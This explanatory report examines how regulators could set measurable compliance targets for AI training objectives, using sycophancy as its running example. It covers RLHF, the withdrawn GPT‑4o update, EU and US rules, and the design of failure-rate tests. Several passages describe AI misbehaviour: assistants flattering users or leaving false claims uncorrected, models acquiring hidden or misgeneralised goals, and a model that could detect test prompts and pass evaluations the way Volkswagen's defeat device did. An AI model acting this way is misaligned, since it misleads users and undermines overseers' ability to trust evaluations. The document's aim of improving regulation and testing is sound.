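# Specifying measurable compliance targets for AI training objectives

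## Training objectives and what an outsider can observe of them

A training objective is the quantity that a developer designs a training process to increase or decrease. For a language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, it might be how well the model predicts the next word of a text, or how highly people rate its answers. The choice of objective affects what the model later does for its users, so regulators and standards bodies increasingly want a say in it. However, someone who has only the finished model cannot determine the objective from it.

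A rule about training usually involves several parties. A legislator writes a duty into law, mostly in general words. A standards body, where experts agree on technical specifications, may turn those words into testable requirements. The duty falls on the provider, the organisation that trains the model or places it on the market. An auditor examines the provider's model or records, and a public authority, the regulator, enforces the rule. All of them need a compliance target, a stated limit on a measurable quantity that a model or training process must meet.

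Sycophancy is a good test case. Suppose a law prohibits providers from training an assistant to win approval by affirming false statements, and an assistant agrees with a user who writes that antibiotics cure flu. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) defines sycophancy as the tendency to affirm a user's stance even when it conflicts with factual accuracy or sound judgment. Agreeing with a user who is right is not a fault, so Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, count only "inappropriate agreement", where the assistant validates a claim that called for correction, qualification or resistance.

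The imagined law forbids a kind of training, but the user with flu sees only an answer. How closely the two are connected depends on how training works.

### How training changes a model

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and returns a probability for each possible next word. The probabilities depend on adjustable numbers called weights, and a large model has billions of them. Training is a search for good values of those weights.

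The search needs a loss: a number computed on training examples that training pushes down by small changes to the weights. It also needs a gradient, which is a list of slopes, one per weight, giving how fast the loss would rise or fall if that weight alone moved a little. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, sets out the standard procedure, gradient descent. Start with random weights, compute the gradient, move every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeat:

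new weights = old weights − η × gradient

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. Training is slow if the rate is too small, and the weights may fluctuate and never settle if it is too large. Computing the gradient over a whole dataset is very slow, so engineers estimate it from a small random batch of examples at each step.

This works only when the loss is differentiable, which means roughly that it has a slope at every point. The function (w − 3)² is differentiable. At w = 5 its slope is 4, so lowering w reduces the loss. A pass/fail count such as "1 if w is below 3, otherwise 0" is not differentiable, because it jumps at 3. Everywhere else its slope is zero, which doesn't show which way to move w.

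Albarghouthi's case is a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into classes. The natural aim is to make as few mistakes as possible, but a count of mistakes has the same flat stretches and jumps, so engineers minimise the squared error instead. If the right label is 1 and any output below 0.5 counts as a mistake, moving the output from 0.40 to 0.41 leaves the count at one but lowers the squared error from 0.36 to about 0.35, and training can use that improvement. Squared error is a surrogate here, a quantity engineers use in place of the one that matters because it is easier to train on. A regulator will usually want to count failures, so the number minimised in training will usually differ from the one in the rule, and a low loss does not by itself prove compliance.

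Developers train a modern assistant in stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next word across a large body of text, and the loss measures how badly it does. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a brief for policymakers, call this objective a "powerful, though far from perfect" proxy for giving a sensible response to any prompt. The later stages are together called post-training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's account of a ChatGPT update that it had to withdraw, describes them. Supervised fine-tuning continues the training on ideal responses written by humans or by existing models. In reinforcement learning, which comes next, the model writes responses to a prompt, something rates them, and an update to the weights makes the higher-rated responses more likely.

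In reinforcement learning, a grader gives a model's output a score, called the reward, and training adjusts the model to increase that score. The grader can be a person, a program or another model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and engineers fit a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. The reward model then acts as the grader. The score can be a simple pass or fail, because the update requires the slope of the probabilities of the model being trained, not the slope of the score.

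Providers rarely use a single reward. OpenAI lists correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with its published rules and whether users like the answer, and says the relative weighting of these signals shapes the final behaviour. A provider can therefore change its training objective by changing one of these weights, without changing any of its public statements.

### Four things that people call "the objective"

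Rudner and Toner separate three levels of specification: what the designer wants, the proxy the designer writes into the system, and what the system does. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) uses "misspecification" for a gap between the first two, and counts the training algorithm and environment as part of the specification, along with the reward.

The scheme needs two adjustments for regulation. First, it should replace what the designer wants with what the provider says it wants, because an outsider can see only the stated aim. Second, it should split "what the system does" into the goals or habits the trained model has acquired and the behaviour users meet, because a provider can change that behaviour without changing the model. "Objective" can therefore mean the stated aim, the computed loss or reward, the acquired goals or habits, or the visible behaviour.

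The GPT‑4o update that OpenAI withdrew shows how a developer's stated aim and the reward computed in training can differ. In late April 2025 the company released a new version of GPT‑4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI discourages sycophancy in its Model Spec, which its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as its formal framework for model behaviour. But engineers had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the shift came from the ratings.

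Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied the same gap in a controlled setting. They picked 20 values, including supportiveness and empathy, that sound harmless but seemed likely to bias an automated grader towards sycophantic answers. They then trained a small open model, Llama 3.2 3B, using grading instructions that either stressed or played down a chosen value. After 1,000 training steps, the versions that stressed the value produced inappropriate agreement 2.95 percentage points more often. The effect was modest, and it was measured in one model with values selected to produce it; values drawn at random moved the result in both directions. Still, an instruction to "be supportive" in a policy document could plausibly lead to training that rewards a model for agreeing with false claims, such as that antibiotics cure flu.

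A common explanation for sycophancy is that human raters prefer to hear that they are right, and a reward model fitted to their choices learns that preference. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* shows that training would then amplify sycophancy if sycophantic answers are over-represented among the high-reward answers that the model already tends to give. Whether real preference data have this tilt depends on the dataset. Bhattacharjee and colleagues computed how much more often raters preferred the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one. The margin was 10.6 points in HH-RLHF, a dataset of crowdworkers' choices published by Anthropic, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where ordinary users vote, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which samples annotators in five countries. For invalid moral or interpersonal claims, it was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and slightly negative in Community Alignment. An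 auditor can therefore learn very little about whether the reward favours flattery from a provider's statement that it "trains on human preferences", and would need the data to find out.

Even a faultless reward does not determine which habits a model acquires. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways training can go wrong. In specification gaming, the reward or the data favour something the designers did not want. In goal misgeneralisation, the model learns an unintended goal that fits the training data but differs from the intended one in new situations. Google DeepMind (2022) points out that this can happen even when the specification is correct. For example, if graders punished every false affirmation, but only on prompts about school science, a model that had learned to tell the truth and one that had learned to correct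 people about school science would earn identical rewards. Their behaviour would differ when a user asked for an opinion on a hopeless business plan.

Models also acquire some habits before any grader scores their answers. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) from five model families whose developers had published both the pretrained base model and later versions. The study put multiple-choice questions to each checkpoint with and without a line such as "I think the answer is B", and read the probabilities of the answer letters. Every base model gave way to claims in the prompt to some degree, and gave more weight to a professor than to an unreliable source. When the user objected to an answer the model had already stated, base models largely kept their answers,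 and every post-trained checkpoint gave way more often than its base. The finding about objections is less settled than the one about claims in the prompt, because Genadi and colleagues, whom the paper cites, found that small base models abandoned their answers about half the time under a bare challenge.

The same experiment distinguishes how much a model defers to the user from how often it changes its answer. A model changes its answer only if the effect of the user's claim is at least as large as the lead its original answer had. If the claim takes 2 units off the right answer's lead on a logarithmic scale, a model with a lead of 3 keeps its answer and a model with a lead of 1 changes it. Both models defer to the user equally, but a tester who records only changed answers would call the first one resistant. Yao and colleagues found that post-training tends to make models firmer in their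 answers, so a model that changes its answer less often may still give the user's claims as much weight as before.

A model's visible behaviour can change without any training. On the Sunday after the GPT‑4o release, OpenAI edited the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery while it prepared to restore the old model. OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, lists both training techniques and system prompts as things to fix. Personal information in the prompt can have the opposite effect. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching user profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. This was more than twice the effect of their grading instructions, though the two experiments used different models and are not strictly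 comparable. The flattery a user receives may therefore result from a profile that the provider inserted just before the question.

### Who can see which

The parties differ a good deal in what they can observe. In the table, "auditor with access" means an auditor whom the provider has allowed to examine its records and model.

| Sense of "objective" | Provider | Auditor with access | Member of the public |
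|---|---|---|---|
| Stated aim | Published rules and internal guidance | The same, if the provider hands over the internal guidance | Published rules |
| Computed loss or reward | Training code, grader instructions, rating data, logs | The same records, as far as they are complete and genuine | Whatever the provider chooses to disclose |
| Acquired goals or habits | Inference from tests and from the model's internals | The same kind of inference, given the weights and ideally earlier checkpoints | The same for models with published weights; otherwise guesses from answers |
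| Visible behaviour | Tests before release, usage logs, complaints | Test prompts put to the product as users meet it | Their own conversations and other people's reports |

The provider's column is the fullest, but OpenAI had the reward in its own code and still did not foresee that it would make an updated model sycophantic. The update did well on the company's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI's pre-release tests did not include one for sycophancy. OpenAI has since begun to measure the distance between aim and behaviour directly. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) calls the Model Spec a "north star" and presents a set of tests for how well models follow it.

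The second row is the hard one for the public to observe. People outside OpenAI know about the thumbs-up signal because the company described it after the rollback, and OpenAI concedes that it said too little about the changes in its release notes. Outsiders could not have identified the signal from conversations alone. Shah and colleagues give two possible reasons for a sycophantic answer: raters may have rewarded agreement with their own views, or some part of the model may infer how the user feels, and this may affect its judgment. Both can be true at once, and the transcript looks the same either way.

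The habits a model acquires in training are even harder to observe, because no one reads them directly and researchers have to infer them. A model may have a hidden objective, which is a goal or bias that it learned in training but does not openly show.

The imagined law about sycophancy is therefore awkward to enforce as written. Its wording ("must not train") refers to the computed reward, which is recorded in the provider's files, but most complainants can bring evidence only about behaviour. A legislator could rewrite the law to regulate behaviour, but it would then catch providers whose reward was sound and miss some whose reward was not.

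### The order of the work

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) arranges technical safety work in a sequence borrowed from safety engineering: specify and validate the desired behaviour, design a system that meets the specification, then verify that it does, so that there is high confidence that the system is what its developers claim. A compliance target for training follows much the same sequence, with extra steps because the person who checks compliance did not train the system.

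1. Decide whether the rule binds the objective, the training process or the behaviour.
2. Turn the legal wording into a rate that someone can count on a sample.
3. Fix the size of the sample and the number of failures it may contain. China's 2025 standard for generative AI is a working example of such numbers.
4. Train towards the target, although a count of failures has no usable gradient.
5. Check what the process rewarded, from the loss and reward curves and from the training records.
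6. Confirm that the declared training run produced the model on the market.
7. Test the finished model for objectives that the records do not show.
8. Judge how much a pass establishes.

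## Choosing whether a rule binds the objective, the process or the behaviour

A legislator can aim the imagined sycophancy law at what the provider is trying to achieve, at how the provider trains the model, or at what the finished model does. One possible wording of each is:

- Objective rule: the provider must state what it trains the assistant to optimise, and must not make users' approval an aim at the expense of accuracy.
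- Process rule: the provider must not reward an answer for pleasing users unless a separate signal penalises factual errors. It must log every reward signal, its weight and every change to either, and must run a sycophancy test before each release.
- Behaviour rule: when a user asserts something false, the assistant may affirm it in at most 2% of its answers. (The 2% is a placeholder.)

To prove a breach of the objective rule, an auditor would compare the provider's statement with its reward code, grader instructions and rating data. If the provider said it trained for accuracy but the code gave most of the weight to thumbs-up ratings, the statement was false. But a vague statement, such as a claim to train an assistant "to be helpful and honest", is nearly impossible to prove false. A provider can also sincerely aim for honesty and still produce a model that flatters, as OpenAI did with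 the withdrawn GPT‑4o update.

A breach of the process rule would show up as a missing log entry, an approval signal with no counterweight, or a release without a test. An auditor can establish these facts without settling what counts as sycophancy. But the provider can get around the rule in several ways. It can give the accuracy signal so little weight that it almost never changes which answer wins. It can pick its fine-tuning examples from conversations that users rated highly, which teaches the same habit without using a reward. It can also run the sycophancy test, get a bad result and release the model anyway, because the rule doesn't require the model to pass.

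Checking the behaviour rule takes only a sample of answers and a count of failures, and anyone with access to the product can collect the sample. China's 2025 standard for generative AI uses counts of this kind. A provider could keep the count low by training on questions that resemble the test, or by giving test accounts a stricter system prompt. It could also train the assistant to be evasive. An answer such as "Many people take antibiotics for flu, and you know your own body best" may not count as affirming a false statement, but it doesn't correct the user's mistake.

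Compliance is less clear if a provider leaves its reward alone and adds a product filter that catches false affirmations before users see them. The provider has complied in substance if the legislator only wanted to protect users from false answers, but the filter leaves the problem in place if the worry was that a model trained to seek approval will also flatter people in ways that no test covers. The legislator has to decide on the rule's purpose before choosing what the rule should bind.

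### What European law requires providers to document

The closest thing now in force to a rule that binds the objective is a documentation duty in the EU's 2024 AI Act. It applies to providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which other companies build into their own products. Annex XI lists the technical documentation these providers must keep.

Providers can show compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (Oliver and Bommasani) includes a form that turns the annex into boxes to fill in. In the box on the training process, the provider describes the main stages of training, the key design choices and "what the model is designed to optimise for". In a second box, the provider explains how and why it made those choices.

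The form's sample answer is not very demanding. In it, the model first learns to predict the next word using the cross-entropy loss, a standard measure of prediction error. The developers then train it on a dataset of human preferences "to align the model with human values and make it more useful". A bare reference to human preferences does not show whether the raters favoured flattery. The sample also omits the weights of different reward signals, the instructions to graders and the source of the ratings, which were the details that mattered in the GPT‑4o episode. A conscientious provider could supply them, but nothing in the sample suggests that it has to.

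Few people get to read the answer. The form marks it for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, and for national authorities, but neither receives it automatically. The AI Office must request it, stating the legal basis and purpose and asking only for what is strictly necessary, and the recipients must keep the contents confidential. The Code only encourages providers to consider publishing some of the documentation.

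The AI Act's *Annex XII* lists the information that downstream providers, the companies that build the model into their own systems, must receive. It includes the model's intended tasks, architecture and licence, and the type and origin of its training data, but not what the model is optimised for.

This creates a gap for high-risk systems, which include many of those used in hiring, credit scoring and education. Annex IV will require their providers to document what the system is designed to optimise for, the output quality they expect, and the metrics and test reports behind their claims. A company that builds a hiring assistant on someone else's model therefore has to describe an objective partly inherited from a supplier that has no standing duty to disclose it. There are two partial remedies. Under Oliver and Bommasani's chapter, providers that sign the Code promise to answer downstream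 requests for information needed to understand the model's capabilities and limitations, normally within 14 days. A national authority checking the hiring assistant can also ask the AI Office to obtain the model's documentation.

The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025. The European Commission spent the first year offering to collaborate with providers, and set 2 August 2026 as the start of full enforcement, including fines. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the documentation duty if they meet certain conditions and the model does not pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

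The Commission can demand documents under Article 91 of the Act. If these are insufficient, it can evaluate the model under Article 92 and request access through a programming interface or to the source code. Article 93 allows it to require corrective measures, up to withdrawing the model from the market. Article 101 allows it to fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. This last ground matters most for an objective rule. The documentation duty lets a provider train on thumbs-up ratings, but the provider risks a fine if it conceals this when the AI Office asks.

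None of these texts sets a numerical target for what a model optimises or how often it may fail. The numbers that have legal effect determine who is covered. The European Commission's guidelines generally count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating point operations (basic steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, images or video. Above 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that a model is among the most capable and subjects its provider to extra duties. For high-risk systems, Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy. The provider chooses the metric and the level, and must declare the level in the instructions for use.

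Harmonised standards, the technical specifications that the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write at the Commission's request, could eventually supply the missing figures. Providers who follow them are legally presumed to meet the requirements they cover. CEN and CENELEC missed their original deadline of April 2025 for the AI Act standards, and even a finished standard may not contain usable numbers. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) cites critics who think compliance with the Act will be hard or impossible to measure, because experts have not agreed on benchmarks for basic concepts such as bias and interpretability. A standard for sycophancy would have the same problem, since it would first have to define when agreement is inappropriate.

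### The American rule on truth and neutrality

The United States has gone further in specifying what a model should aim for, but only for models the federal government buys. In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025). It directs agencies to buy only large language models "developed in accordance with" two principles. Under truth-seeking, models "shall be truthful in responding to user prompts seeking factual information or analysis" and must acknowledge uncertainty. Under ideological neutrality, developers "shall not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's outputs, unless the user prompts for those judgments or can readily see them.

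The order mixes all three forms of rule. "Developed in accordance with" is about the process, "shall be truthful" is about behaviour, and "intentionally encode" is about the developer's purpose. They require different evidence. If an official asked an assistant whether antibiotics cure flu and it said yes, the answer would breach the duty to be truthful even if nobody intended it. To prove that a developer intentionally encoded a judgment, an agency would need to know why the engineers chose a dataset or wrote an instruction.

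In practice agencies accept documents, and mostly the vendor's own. The order itself told the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how agencies carry out the president's policy, to let vendors be transparent about ideological judgments by disclosing a system prompt, specifications or evaluations. It also told OMB to avoid requiring the disclosure of model weights where practicable. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), the resulting memo, makes agencies request four things in every purchase of a language model:

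- an acceptable use policy;
- a model, system or data card, which typically summarises the training process, known risks and test scores;
- resources such as tutorials for users;
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles.

An agency that wants more assurance can ask what the developer did in pre-training and post-training that affects factual accuracy. It can also ask about system prompts, content filters and the methods and results of the vendor's bias tests, such as matched pairs of prompts on political topics. The post-training question comes closest to covering the reward, and an agency concerned about sycophancy could use it to ask about approval ratings. But OMB sets no required score for any of these tests. Hickok (2026) criticises the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The first criticism seems right for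 anything that depends on training, because a vendor that chooses its own test can choose one its model passes.

In the memo, OMB tells agencies to make the relevant requirements material to eligibility and payment, so they can end the contract of a vendor who refuses to fix a breach. The memo expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs contracts that agencies across the government use, then tried to turn the principles into a contract clause. According to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*, the March 2026 draft required contractors to "make commercial efforts to ensure" compliance with the principles, while the June draft required them to "ensure" it. This change in wording would substantially change what the government had to prove. The June draft also named the prohibited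 methods. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) explains that contractors could not intentionally embed partisan judgments through the selection of training data, fine-tuning, system prompts or other configuration.

GSA dropped most of this in the clause it issued on 28 September 2026. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) describes the replacement as a single obligation. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that the contractor must now use "reasonable efforts to design, train, and configure the LLM" to answer factual questions and to prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity. MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that the clause took effect on 19 October. Formal rulemaking is still to come.

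A batch of false answers could be enough to prove breach of a duty to "ensure" truthfulness. If the duty is one of reasonable efforts, the agency needs training records to show that the contractor trained or configured the model with less care than it reasonably could have. However, the sentence containing the reasonable-efforts duty also provides that the contractor "must acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". On one reading, the effort qualifier does not cover that part, so a single overconfident answer would be a breach.

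The government has kept a behavioural check alongside the effort duty. FedScoop reports that the government may run automated assessments for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content", and may suspend use of a model at any time. It can therefore stop using a model that does badly without proving that the contractor did anything wrong. Letson and colleagues report that the June draft did not require the government to disclose its benchmarks, test data or methods. Secrecy makes it harder to train for the test, but a contractor that doesn't know the test or the pass mark has no target to work towards.

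Lawyers have welcomed the retreat but still have concerns. In FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, Jessica Tillipman of George Washington University says the changes reflect how unworkable the original requirement is, both technically and contractually. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation says she does not know exactly what "unsolicited ideological content" means. An agency would have to define the term before it could count such content.

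A smaller provision, which gives the contractor seven days to report a material change to the model that materially increases bias or makes its outputs less truthful, may be more useful to a drafter than the main duty. It needs no absolute pass mark because it compares the model with its previous version. A contractor that shipped an update like the withdrawn GPT‑4o release would probably have to report it, but would notice the change only if it had tested both versions for sycophancy, which OpenAI had not done.

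### The argument for binding behaviour

Supporters of outcome rules begin with the limits on what a regulator can see. Many training records are trade secrets, and even a complete set wouldn't show what habits the model acquired. The American rules deliberately exclude model weights from the evidence. A rule about behaviour avoids most of these problems and lets the provider find the cheapest way to comply. It also stays relevant for longer. A ban on rewarding user approval could become obsolete as soon as developers adopt a training method that does not use rewards, while a ceiling on false affirmations would still apply.

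Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark take the idea furthest in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). They argue that governments lack the technical knowledge to write detailed rules for AI, and that self-regulation does not hold companies to democratic demands. In their scheme, the government sets the outcomes and licenses private regulators, and AI companies must buy oversight from one of them. The regulators compete to find better ways of achieving the outcomes. For sycophancy, the government might set the 2% ceiling, and one regulator might enforce it by inspecting preference data while another tests the live product every day.

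Companies might choose the most lenient private regulator. To guard against this, the government oversees the private regulators and can revoke the licence of any that fails to achieve the required outcome. The government must be able to measure that outcome itself, so a regulatory market still depends on a numerical measure of sycophancy that the government trusts.

In *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (2017), the regulation scholar Cary Coglianese urges caution about outcome rules in general, arguing that the case for them is still largely theoretical despite their popularity. A firm has a reason to improve whatever the regulator measures, which may differ from what the regulator cares about. Volkswagen, for example, sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and reduced emissions only during them. A language model that can tell test prompts from ordinary conversations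 could pass a sycophancy test in the same way, possibly without anyone at the provider planning it.

### The argument for binding the process or the objective

Some failures are too rare for tests to find reliably. Suppose an assistant encourages a user's dangerous delusion in 1 of every 100,000 conversations. A test of 1,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of including a case, yet a service that handles 10 million conversations a day would produce around 100 cases daily. A regulator who relies on counting failures will usually learn about the problem from the people it has harmed. A process rule can require precautions before release, whether or not a test would have caught the failure.

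Coglianese and David Lazer describe a version of this approach in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003). The regulator requires each firm to analyse its own risks and plan its own controls, instead of prescribing a technique or a result. They argue that this suits cases where the regulator can't easily measure outcomes and firms differ too much for one method to fit them all. Much of AI training seems to meet both conditions. Firms may produce the paperwork and change little else, like the provider that runs a sycophancy test and ignores the result. A drafter can reduce this danger by tying each document to a decision. For example, the rule could forbid release after a bad test result until a named executive has approved a written explanation.

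Process rules also depend on honest records. Marino and Lane point out that compliance information may come from untrusted sources, and that verifying it without direct access to what it describes is still an open research problem. A regulator who cannot check a log against the training run relies on the provider's word, much as with a rule on the objective.

On its own, a duty to state the objective is the weakest of the three, but it costs little and helps discourage flattery that contains no false statement, which the other two handle badly. If an assistant calls a hopeless business plan "bold and worth exploring", a grader could argue either way about whether that answer is flattery. An instruction to the automated grader to "prefer the answer the user will enjoy" is much less ambiguous. A provider has a reason not to write that instruction if it must disclose its grader instructions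 and faces a fine for misleading the regulator about them.

### Choosing and combining

The choice depends on the harm and on what the authority can obtain. A drafter should ask at least these questions:

- Can a grader recognise the failure in a single answer? If so, a behaviour rule is workable. If the harm is a slant spread over thousands of defensible answers, the reward and the grader instructions are better evidence.
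- Does the failure happen often enough to appear in a sample that the authority can afford? If not, the rule has to require precautions.
- Can the authority get the training records and check them? Without that power, objective and process rules reward whichever provider writes the best documents.
- Who controls the cause? User profiles and system prompts can change how much an assistant agrees with people, and the company that sets them may not be the one that trained the model. A rule on training would miss that company.
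- What should the provider do after failing? A failure rate doesn't show which reward signal to change. Marino and Lane make a similar point about automated compliance checks: a bare verdict or a single score doesn't give whoever has to repair the system enough to start work.

For sycophancy, the main rule should probably be a ceiling on the failure rate, because false affirmation is visible in a single answer and measurements show it happens often enough to count. The duty to log reward signals and their weights should support this rule, so that the authority can find out why a model failed and catch a provider that trained for the test. The auditor can then compare the stated objective with the log.

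The law should also specify in advance what happens when a provider meets one rule but breaks the other. If a model exceeds the ceiling although its training records are in order, the provider should have to fix the model, but a heavy fine would punish a company that took reasonable care. If a model passes but its log shows an approval signal with nothing to offset it, the provider has broken the process rule, and the authority has good reason to test the model again with prompts the provider has not seen.

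## Turning a legal requirement into a rate that can be counted

The main rule on sycophancy caps how often an assistant may affirm a user's false statement, but a cap of 2% means little until someone decides what the 2% is a share of. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, want a public authority to set the acceptable probability of failure and the range of inputs it applies to before any test. They take the idea from aviation, where a safety-critical function such as flight control may fail with a probability of at most one in a billion per working hour. Nobody could check that limit if it didn't specify "per working hour". The equivalent for a language model is a failure rate, the share of outputs in a defined population that break the requirement.

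Many legal duties do not describe outputs. Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, extracted 1,003 obligations from eleven documents, including financial regulations, AI statutes and the behaviour specifications that OpenAI and Anthropic publish. They used three language models to classify whether an assistant could comply with or violate each obligation in a single response or tool call. The majority classification was yes for 68% of the obligations in the developers' specifications, but for only 25.4% of those in the financial conduct rules. Law tends to bind the firm even when it concerns a system's outputs. Article 50 of the AI Act, for example, requires providers to design their systems so that people learn they are dealing with an AI. No single answer can comply with a duty to design, so a drafter has to restate the duty as a claim about answers.

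Rhodes and Singer found that when they restated requirements as rules, the rules kept the obligation but tended to lose its qualifiers, which raises the measured failure rate. For example, if a sycophancy rule lost its exception for fiction, writing dialogue for a novelist's character who believes in astrology would count as a failure.

### The unit and the failure test

The unit can be an answer, a conversation or a user's whole week. Take a model that affirms 1.6% of the false statements users make. If its failures were independent, a user who made five false statements in a conversation would have a 7.7% chance of hearing at least one of them affirmed, and a user who made 20 in a week would have a 28% chance. Rhodes and Singer's results show a similar jump. They wrote four prompts for each rule and tested GPT‑4o on the hard constraints in OpenAI's Model Spec, meaning rules worded with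 "must" or similar. It failed on 36.2% of the prompts, but it broke 70.7% of the rules at least once. (Independent failures would have given about 83%, so the failures clustered somewhat.)

Counting false affirmations per answer works best because a grader can judge each answer alone. Counting per conversation suits harms that build up over many turns, such as encouraging a delusion. A weekly rate per user comes closest to what a person experiences, but the tester needs logs that link each user's conversations.

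Next comes the failure test, which should be a short series of questions that a grader can answer yes or no:

1. Does the user assert a factual claim that matters to the request?
2. Do the reference sources named in the rule contradict the claim?
3. Does the answer endorse the claim or leave it uncorrected?

An answer fails if all three replies are yes, so an evasive answer such as "you know your own body best" fails. The law's word "affirming" doesn't obviously cover silence, so the rule has to include it explicitly. The rule also has to specify how to score cases where the assistant declines to engage. Rhodes and Singer leave these cases out of their score and report them separately, since a model could otherwise improve its score by refusing selectively. When they counted every such case as a violation of the Model Spec, the scores of the three models they compared fell by 1.3 to 2.9 points.

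### The sampling frame, the weights and the count

A sampling frame is the defined set of prompts, outputs or records from which the tester draws test items. The choice of frame can determine whether a model passes. Suppose, using invented figures, that the same model is given three kinds of message containing a false claim.

| Kind of message | Model's failure rate | Share of such messages in live traffic | Share of a balanced question bank |
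|---|---|---|---|
| User mentions the claim in passing | 0.5% | 80% | one third |
| User argues for the claim | 4% | 15% | one third |
| User repeats the claim after a correction | 12% | 5% | one third |
| **Overall failure rate** | | **1.6%** | **5.5%** |

The same model meets the 2% ceiling on live traffic and misses it badly on the question bank. Both frames are reasonable, because live traffic reflects what users typically meet, and the balanced bank includes enough stubborn users to measure how the model treats them. A tester can get both benefits by sampling the three kinds equally and weighting each result by its share of traffic, which gives 1.6% again. But the provider usually holds the traffic shares, so the authority needs a way to obtain and check them.

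The population also has to exclude messages on which the model could not fail. If one message in 50 contains a false claim, a model that affirms 1.6% of false claims does so in only 0.03% of all its answers. Almost any assistant would meet a 2% ceiling measured over all answers.

Some drafters will also want to weight by harm, because affirming that antibiotics cure flu is worse than agreeing with a wrong date for a battle. Rhodes and Singer give hard constraints a weight of 5 and softer rules 1.5. But a weighted score is no longer a share of answers, and most readers would find a ceiling on it hard to interpret. A separate, lower ceiling for claims that could injure someone is probably easier to explain and enforce.

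The last choice is how to combine verdicts when several graders read the same answer. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, had three models grade five OpenAI models against the Model Spec. In the scenarios where the five models' answers differed most, all five failed together 9.7% of the time when a failure required a majority of graders to object, and 49.4% of the time when it required only one. Guo and Wolfe, who built OpenAI's own test, use a single grader. It scores each answer five times from 1 to 7, and the answer passes if the median is 6 or 7. Lowering the cut-off to 5 could raise a model's pass rate but not reduce it, so the rule should state the cut-off.

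With these choices made, the sycophancy rule could read as follows:

- Population: answers to messages in which a user asserts a false factual claim that matters to the request, excluding fiction and other content the user knowingly asked for.
- Limit: at most 2% of these answers may endorse the claim or leave it uncorrected.
- Sampling: equal numbers from the three kinds of message, weighted by each kind's share of the previous quarter's traffic.
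- Grading: an answer fails if at least two of three graders say so, and the tester corrects the total for the graders' known error rates.

How many messages it takes to check a 2% limit is a separate calculation.

### Four places to find test prompts

Only live traffic shows what users receive, including the effects of system prompts and user profiles. The tester first has to find the messages that contain a false claim. A program that searches for them will miss some, probably the subtle ones, so the rate will cover only the claims it can detect. Because the provider holds the logs, an outside tester needs legal access, safeguards for users' privacy and some assurance that nobody has removed embarrassing conversations.

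A fixed question bank asks every model the same questions, which makes it good for comparing models or successive versions of one model. Guo and Wolfe's bank has 596 prompts covering 225 clauses of the Model Spec. GPT‑4o complied on 72% of them and GPT‑5 Thinking on 89%. They advise against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because they did not weight the prompts by importance or by how often such requests occur. The prompts are also simple and everyday. Once a bank circulates, developers may also train on it by accident.

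Adversarial prompts come from a deliberate search for failures, so they are the best way to find out whether a serious failure is possible but a poor way to estimate how common it is. Anthropic warns that one model may look better than another in the frequencies from its automated searches only because the searchers didn't find the set-up that would have made it fail. Choosing scenarios where models disagree can also greatly raise the measured rate. Zhang and colleagues found that graders objected to at least one of five OpenAI models in 23.9% of randomly chosen scenarios and 82.1% of those chosen because the five models' answers diverged. Pressure affects some models far more than others. In Rhodes and Singer's test, GPT‑4o's compliance score was 21 points lower on adversarial requests than on plain ones, while the scores of two Claude models barely changed.

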